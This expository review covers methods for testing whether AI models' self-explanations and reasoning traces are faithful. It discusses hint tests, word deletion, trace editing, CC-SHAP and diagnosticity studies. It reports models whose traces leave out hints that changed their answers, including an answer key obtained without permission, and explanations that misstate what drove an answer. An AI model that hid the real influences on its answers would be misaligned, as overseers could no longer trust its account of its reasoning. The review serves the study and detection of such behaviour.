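Some studies report that readers can judge faithfulness quite consistently, but they use the word for a different property. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images and called a trace faithful if the final answer matches the conclusion of the written reasoning. They say this definition is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's, and that they chose it because a model's internal process is so hard to test.

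This is easy to judge because the text contains everything a reader needs. Three judge models gave the same verdict on 92% of the traces in one dataset and 94% in another, and kappas between pairs of judges ranged from 0.82 to 0.90.

A mismatch between reasoning and answer can show a reader that an explanation is unfaithful. In one test, Zhao and colleagues began the model's trace with misleading reasoning. Many of the correct answers that followed contradicted the trace, so the written argument can't have led to them in the way a reader would assume. A match is much less informative. The model that answers No to practically everything gave an unfaithful explanation that matched its answer. Zhao and colleagues also found that rewarding models for a match during training can make their answers and reasoning agree again. That could happen because the reasoning has started to determine the answer,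 or because the model has learned to write reasoning that fits an answer it would have given anyway.

*SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in yet another sense. Its models answer questions about where things are in a picture, and a trace is faithful if it fits the objects and positions that the dataset records for that picture. Six annotators scored 198 traces, two annotators per trace, with the picture and the correct answer in front of them. The rank correlation was only 0.44 between two annotators' scores and 0.49 between the judge model's scores and an annotator's. Readers can therefore disagree a good deal even when they have all the evidence they need.

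Sousa and colleagues say that a model has taken a "shortcut" when its answer is right but its trace gets a low score. Shortcuts made up 26% of the right answers from the model Qwen3-VL-8B when one judge model scored the traces, and 59% when another did. Some of the low-scoring traces only restate the question, for example by saying that yes, there is a teddy bear to the right of the hanging bears. That is a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the model failed to examine the picture, because a person who had looked carefully might say the same thing.

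Sousa and colleagues call faithfulness "an intrinsically subjective judgment" and treat agreement between people as the most one can expect from any rater. That is reasonable for the quality they measured, which one could call grounding, but not for faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which depends on what the model did.

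## How is faithfulness tested without raters, and how good are the tests?

A researcher who can run a model can test its explanation instead of judging it from the text alone. If the explanation is that certain words led to the answer, the researcher can change those words and see whether the answer changes. Most tests of faithfulness build on this idea but differ in what is changed and what counts as a failure.

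### Removing the cited words

The simplest tests are for highlights. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer to the input x, let r be the highlighted words, and let x∖r be the input without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that sufficiency is the change in confidence when the highlighted words are the only input. Confusingly, sufficiency should be low, because those words should be nearly enough on their own.

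Suppose a model is 90% sure that the Gadahn and Arcandor sentences express the same relation, and it highlights "known as". If its confidence falls to 30% without the phrase and to 80% with only the phrase, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10, which are both good scores. But a model that highlighted every word would get a perfect sufficiency of 0, so the scores mean little unless the highlights are short. They can also conflict with similar scores, such as the number of important words a researcher must delete before the model's answer changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that the explanations that do best on that test may have the worst sufficiency.

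According to the same survey, these scores are unsuitable for natural language explanations. A free-text explanation may call Arcandor a company and Gadahn a person when neither "company" nor "person" is in the input, so those words can't be deleted from it. The researcher first has to work out what the explanation implies about a changed input.

### Testing "known as"

The model that answers Yes for Gadahn and Arcandor explains that both sentences have "known as" between two names. This explanation implies that the phrase matters and the particular names don't. Two edits to the second sentence can test that. The first deletes the phrase, leaving "Arcandor was Karstadt in 2000." The second keeps the phrase but replaces the names with those of two invented companies, giving "Velmar was known as Tostrup in 2000."

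| Without "known as" | With new names | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The phrase matters and the names don't, as the explanation implies. |
| Yes | No | The names matter and the phrase doesn't. The model may remember that Arcandor and Karstadt are connected. |
| No | No | The model needs both the phrase and something about the original names, so the explanation is incomplete. |
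| Yes | Yes | Either the phrase or the names would be enough, or the answer depends on something else. |

None of these interpretations is certain. The model might answer No to "Arcandor was Karstadt in 2000" just because the sentence is odd. The sentence also suggests that Karstadt was another name for Arcandor, so a model that relies on that idea could still answer Yes. Replacing "known as" instead of deleting it helps separate these possibilities. If the model answers Yes to "Arcandor was called Karstadt in 2000", it probably relies on the meaning of "known as" and not on the exact words. If it answers Yes after both edits, a sentence about something else entirely can help check whether it answers Yes to everything.

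An explanation can pass both tests and still leave out something important. The researcher could leave the sentence unchanged and ask about Arcandor and the year 2000 instead of Arcandor and Karstadt. If the model answers Yes for both pairs, it is ignoring which entities the question is about, the kind of mistake Guo and colleagues suspected. The explanation leaves this out, and neither of the first two edits would have revealed it.

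### Adding a hint

Another kind of test adds something that should be irrelevant and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In an early version from 2023, researchers inserted a word into the input. If the answer changed and the explanation didn't mention the word, the explanation failed. The same year, Miles Turpin and others used hints, such as a suggested answer in the prompt.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the largest recent test of this kind, with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public and 498 multiple-choice questions. It has four steps:

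1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the answer changes to that option, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
4. For influenced answers only, a classifier decides whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

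By the main classifier, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second classifier first looked for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other judge models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%. The two differ even more on particular hints:

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrases and judges) |
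|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge hints that apply social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, but by the second classifier they acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. Young also states that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two classifiers, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks third and ninth respectively.

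This is probably because the classifiers measure different things. The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion but justifies the same option on other grounds could pass the first check and fail the second. The second check is closer to a test of faithfulness, because a trace can mention a hint and still misrepresent its effect. But it relies on a judge model to interpret the trace, which brings back some of the difficulty of judging faithfulness by reading.

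Some answers counted as influenced by the hint may have changed for other reasons. Each model answered once per condition, and almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer. In a sixth condition, Young only moved the wrong option to first place, and answers switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If rewording a prompt by itself causes about as many switches, it could account for up to 29% of the 650 cases in the table's first row. In those cases the hint had no effect, so leaving it out of the trace would not be unfaithful.

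The results also depend on how obvious the hints are. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study, compared with the 39% that Yanda Chen and others reported in 2025. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies, so neither figure is a definitive measure of its faithfulness.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, although a final answer may leave out the hint because it leaves out most of the reasoning.

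An explanation passes a hint test by mentioning one influence that the researcher already knew about. The test doesn't check the other reasons in the explanation.

### Editing the reasoning trace

Tests of reasoning traces often edit the trace itself. Tamera Lanham and others introduced four such edits in 2023: cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake and having the model continue from there, rewording the beginning, and replacing the whole trace with dots. An unchanged answer counts as a failure, except after rewording, when the answer should stay the same because the reasoning does.

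Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the inserted-mistake test with the question of what 3! equals. The original trace multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 to get 6. When the researcher changes the result to 8, the model still answers 6, so the trace fails the test. But a person who noticed the mistake would also answer 6. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the test assumes the model needs the trace, even though traces improved accuracy only slightly in the original experiments. If the model can answer from the question alone, its trace will fail even if it accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

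If the answer does change, the written text influenced it, but the influence may not follow the argument a reader sees. In Levy and colleagues' example, the phrase "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

A fourth approach, which Admoni and colleagues also took, leaves the text alone and asks whether the same parts of the input matter for the answer and for the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank measure this with a score called CC-SHAP. It starts from Shapley values, which estimate a word's contribution by hiding many different combinations of words and averaging the word's effect on the model's output. If φⱼ is the value for word j, its share of the total is

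rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ_N|)

where N is the number of words (strictly, of tokens, which can be parts of words). An explanation is longer than an answer, so the shares are averages over everything the model writes. This gives one list of shares for the answer, C(P), and one for the explanation, C(E). Then

CC-SHAP = 1 − (cosine distance between C(P) and C(E))

The score is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, and around 0 if they have little in common. Suppose "known as" has a share of 0.7 in the answer, the names 0.2 and the rest 0.1, while in the explanation the shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, in the same order. The score is then 0.29/0.54, or about 0.54. Real scores were far lower. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, the averages for 11 models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18.

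Even a perfect score would not show that the explanation is true. For example, the explanations "the phrase 'known as' shows that the relations match" and "the phrase 'known as' shows that Arcandor changed its name by law" could both depend mainly on the words "known as", even though they make different claims.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does something similar inside the model. It identifies internal features, or concepts, that are active both when the model answers directly and when it writes its reasoning. It then removes these shared concepts from the computation of the direct answer and measures the fall in that answer's probability, Δp. A large fall is evidence that the shared concepts support the answer. A value near zero provides little evidence of this, and may indicate that the model wrote its reasoning to fit an answer it had reached another way. Unlike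 matching lists, this tests for a cause, but a shared concept could matter for the answer even if the reasoning misdescribes its role.

### Three assumptions and the objections to them

Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
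- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

They point out that the prediction assumption is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One pair of similar inputs with similar answers but different explanations counts against a method, while a proof would have to cover a huge number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

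The model assumption is more believable if "the same predictions" means the same on every possible input, but no experiment can check that. It seems false if agreement on one input is enough, because a model that answers No to everything and a model that compares people with companies both answer No for Gadahn and Arcandor but would differ on other inputs. The linearity assumption fails in the third row of the "known as" table, where the phrase matters only in combination with the names.

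In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions do not hold for language models and that existing tests are therefore unsuitable for self-explanations. They make four main objections.

The first is that the same model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer after an edit may not be caused by the edit. Single runs are therefore unreliable, but repeating each condition largely solves the problem. If a model outputs Yes 28 times in 30 with "known as" and 3 times in 30 without it, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

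Language models are also sensitive to wording, and even removing a comma can change an answer. Repeating the test doesn't correct for this, because removing the comma may have the same effect every time, but a control edit does. In the Arcandor sentence, one could delete "in 2000", which the explanation doesn't cite. If that changes the answer as often as deleting "known as", the words the explanation cites have no special influence on the answer.

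Edited inputs can also be unnatural, and a model may refuse to answer or react to the unnaturalness itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that text written by another model may contain hidden patterns that a model can exploit. Replacing a phrase with an ordinary alternative is safer than leaving a gap in the sentence, although every replacement introduces new words.

The fourth objection, that models can answer from memory, is harder to deal with. Some models still predict the sentiment of a review after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can itself be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because the model didn't need the cited words. But a model can use words it doesn't need. It may rely on "known as" when the phrase is there and on memorized facts about Karstadt when it isn't. Using invented names prevents the model from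 relying on those facts, but it tests a slightly different question.

With these precautions the tests still give useful evidence, so calling them "unsuitable" seems too strong. The word fairly describes tests that run each input once, delete words and have no control.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that nearly all the tests measure self-consistency, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. They say their own test, CC-SHAP, also measures self-consistency, though they think it comes a little closer to the model's workings.

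They also ran eight existing tests on the same models, which nobody had done before. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 hardly reacts to edits, so it always passed the tests that require a stable answer, which add a suggested answer or reword the trace. It never passed the tests that require a changed answer, which shorten the trace or insert a mistake.

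Different tests can disagree, since an explanation can reveal a hint and still play no part in producing the answer. So it makes little sense to quote any one test's percentage as a model's faithfulness.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can check whether a faithfulness test works by applying it where the true reason for a model's answer is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by altering models with false information. In one example, they altered one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer No to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should be faithful only for the first.

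A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. The share of pairs for which it does so is its diagnosticity, a measure that Zaman and Srivastava adapted from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). If F is the test's score, u the faithful explanation and v the unfaithful one, then

diagnosticity = (number of pairs with F(u) > F(v)) / (number of pairs)

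A test that scored explanations at random, without ties, would get 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on two small models and four tasks, and no test was significantly better than chance for every model and task. Rewording the trace was the most reliable test, scoring above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, but significantly so in only five. On fact-checking, replacing the trace with dots scored 0.824 for one model and 0.280 for the other, so for the second model it usually scored the wrong explanation higher. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance.

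Some of the worst scores are misleading, however, because the formula counts a tie as a loss. Inserting a random word scored 0.000 everywhere, far below what guessing would score, but this test only gives a pass or a fail. If both explanations pass every time, diagnosticity is 0, even though the test has never scored the wrong one higher. Ties probably also explain much of the advantage that Zaman and Srivastava found for tests with continuous scores. On fact-checking, the score for cutting the trace short rose from 0.030 to 0.752 when they measured the change in the answer's probability instead of only whether the answer changed. Probabilities are still worth using, because a test that nearly always ties provides little information.

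The known reasons are also more certain in some tasks than in others. To check the changes, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was the more predictable text to the model. It nearly always was in fact-checking, but less than half the time in a task on analogies between capital cities. In that task, CC-SHAP for traces scored 0.939 on one model and 0.318 on the other, and both scores are hard to interpret. The main experiments also used explanations written for the purpose instead of the models' own. The study gives good reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't rank them very precisely.

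### Experiments on ordinary behaviour

Hints and false facts are artificial, but in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of odd behaviour in response to mostly real user requests. Their system samples 30 responses to each request. An investigator model picks out something unexpected, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the request and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

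In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". Renaming just one of them also removed most of the errors. The surrounding code made no difference, and a comment explaining what the parameters really do helped only a little. The investigator applied the "known as" test thoroughly, using repeated runs and natural replacements and checking several rival explanations.

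The same method can detect an unfaithful trace without a planted hint. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's fame may also have played a part, which one could test by putting an obscure show first, but the trace left out the show's position on the list, which accounted for most of its picks.

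Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on the results of such experiments. Models trained to answer Yes or No to whether a given edit would change their behaviour became substantially better at it, even on kinds of hints they had not seen in training. But a model trained on another model's results predicted that model's behaviour as well as the other model itself did, so there was no sign that the models used special knowledge of their own workings.

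Training the models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. Five observer models read a conversation, with or without the explanation, and predicted the effects of edits. Before training, the explanations did not help. After training, they helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations do help observers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Mayne's models explained classifications of tidy tables of facts, while theirs had to explain mistakes and other surprises in long conversations. If so, explanations help least with mistakes and surprises, the behaviour that most needs explaining.

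The method covers only causes that someone can change by editing the request. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out unstable behaviour, such as the heroine of a story changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. They use "explanation" to mean a testable claim about the model's behaviour, not an account of its internal computation.

### A check that the explanation can fail

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a check supports an explanation only if the check could have refuted it. They discuss a tool that describes a model's internal state in English and scores the description by how well a second program can rebuild the state from it. Suppose a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second program may be able to rebuild the state from the first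 part alone. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might then hardly change the score.

They contrast this with an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first arrives at "Texas" and then at "Austin". When researchers suppressed the internal feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

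Some of the tests described above meet this standard better than others. A hint test can refute an explanation's implied claim that nothing else influenced the answer, but not the reasons the explanation gives. CC-SHAP can show that an explanation draws on the wrong words, but it can't refute a false account of what those words did. Deleting "known as" can refute the stated reason itself. Some explanations can't fail any test. For example, "A full comparison of the two sentences leaves no doubt that the relation is identical" implies nothing about what the model would do if a word changed, so it gets no credit for faithfulness.

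Šekrst and Geld propose crediting an explanation in proportion to the correct predictions it yields. This works only if the predictions are risky, since anyone can guess the answers of a model that almost always outputs No.

### What to do with imperfect tests

Proportional credit fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree and can vary with the input. The explanation "known as" might account for a model's answers well for companies and badly for people, which would be enough for someone who uses the model only for companies. It is hard to say how much faithfulness is enough, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave that question open.

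Another remedy is to use several tests together. Suppose an unfaithful explanation has a 50% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests fail independently, only 12.5% of unfaithful explanations pass all three. If the tests tend to miss the same explanations, up to 50% do. For example, GPT-2 scored 100% on two different tests because it ignored the edits. It is therefore better to combine tests that reward opposite behaviour, such as one where the answer should change and one where it should stay the same.

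Models with planted reasons are the best available check on the tests, but a test that succeeds on them may not work on behaviour that wasn't planted. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity and had helped investigators uncover planted behaviour in earlier work. On naturally occurring behaviour, an observer with only the conversation ranked a true claim about an edit above a false one about 81% of the time, and did no better with any of the tools. A planted reason tends to stand out because, unlike a natural cause such as the names "max" and "min", it is foreign to the conversation.

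Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also valuing explanations for helping people make good decisions and act on them. They would treat a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. This would not replace faithfulness, since they caution that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

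The caveat is too strict for some actions and right for others. If a doctor can check the cited evidence against the patient's records, the argument is as good as that evidence, whatever led the model to produce it. But an engineer who reads that a model relies on "known as" and spends a month collecting training examples to correct this will have wasted the work if the model was really relying on the names.
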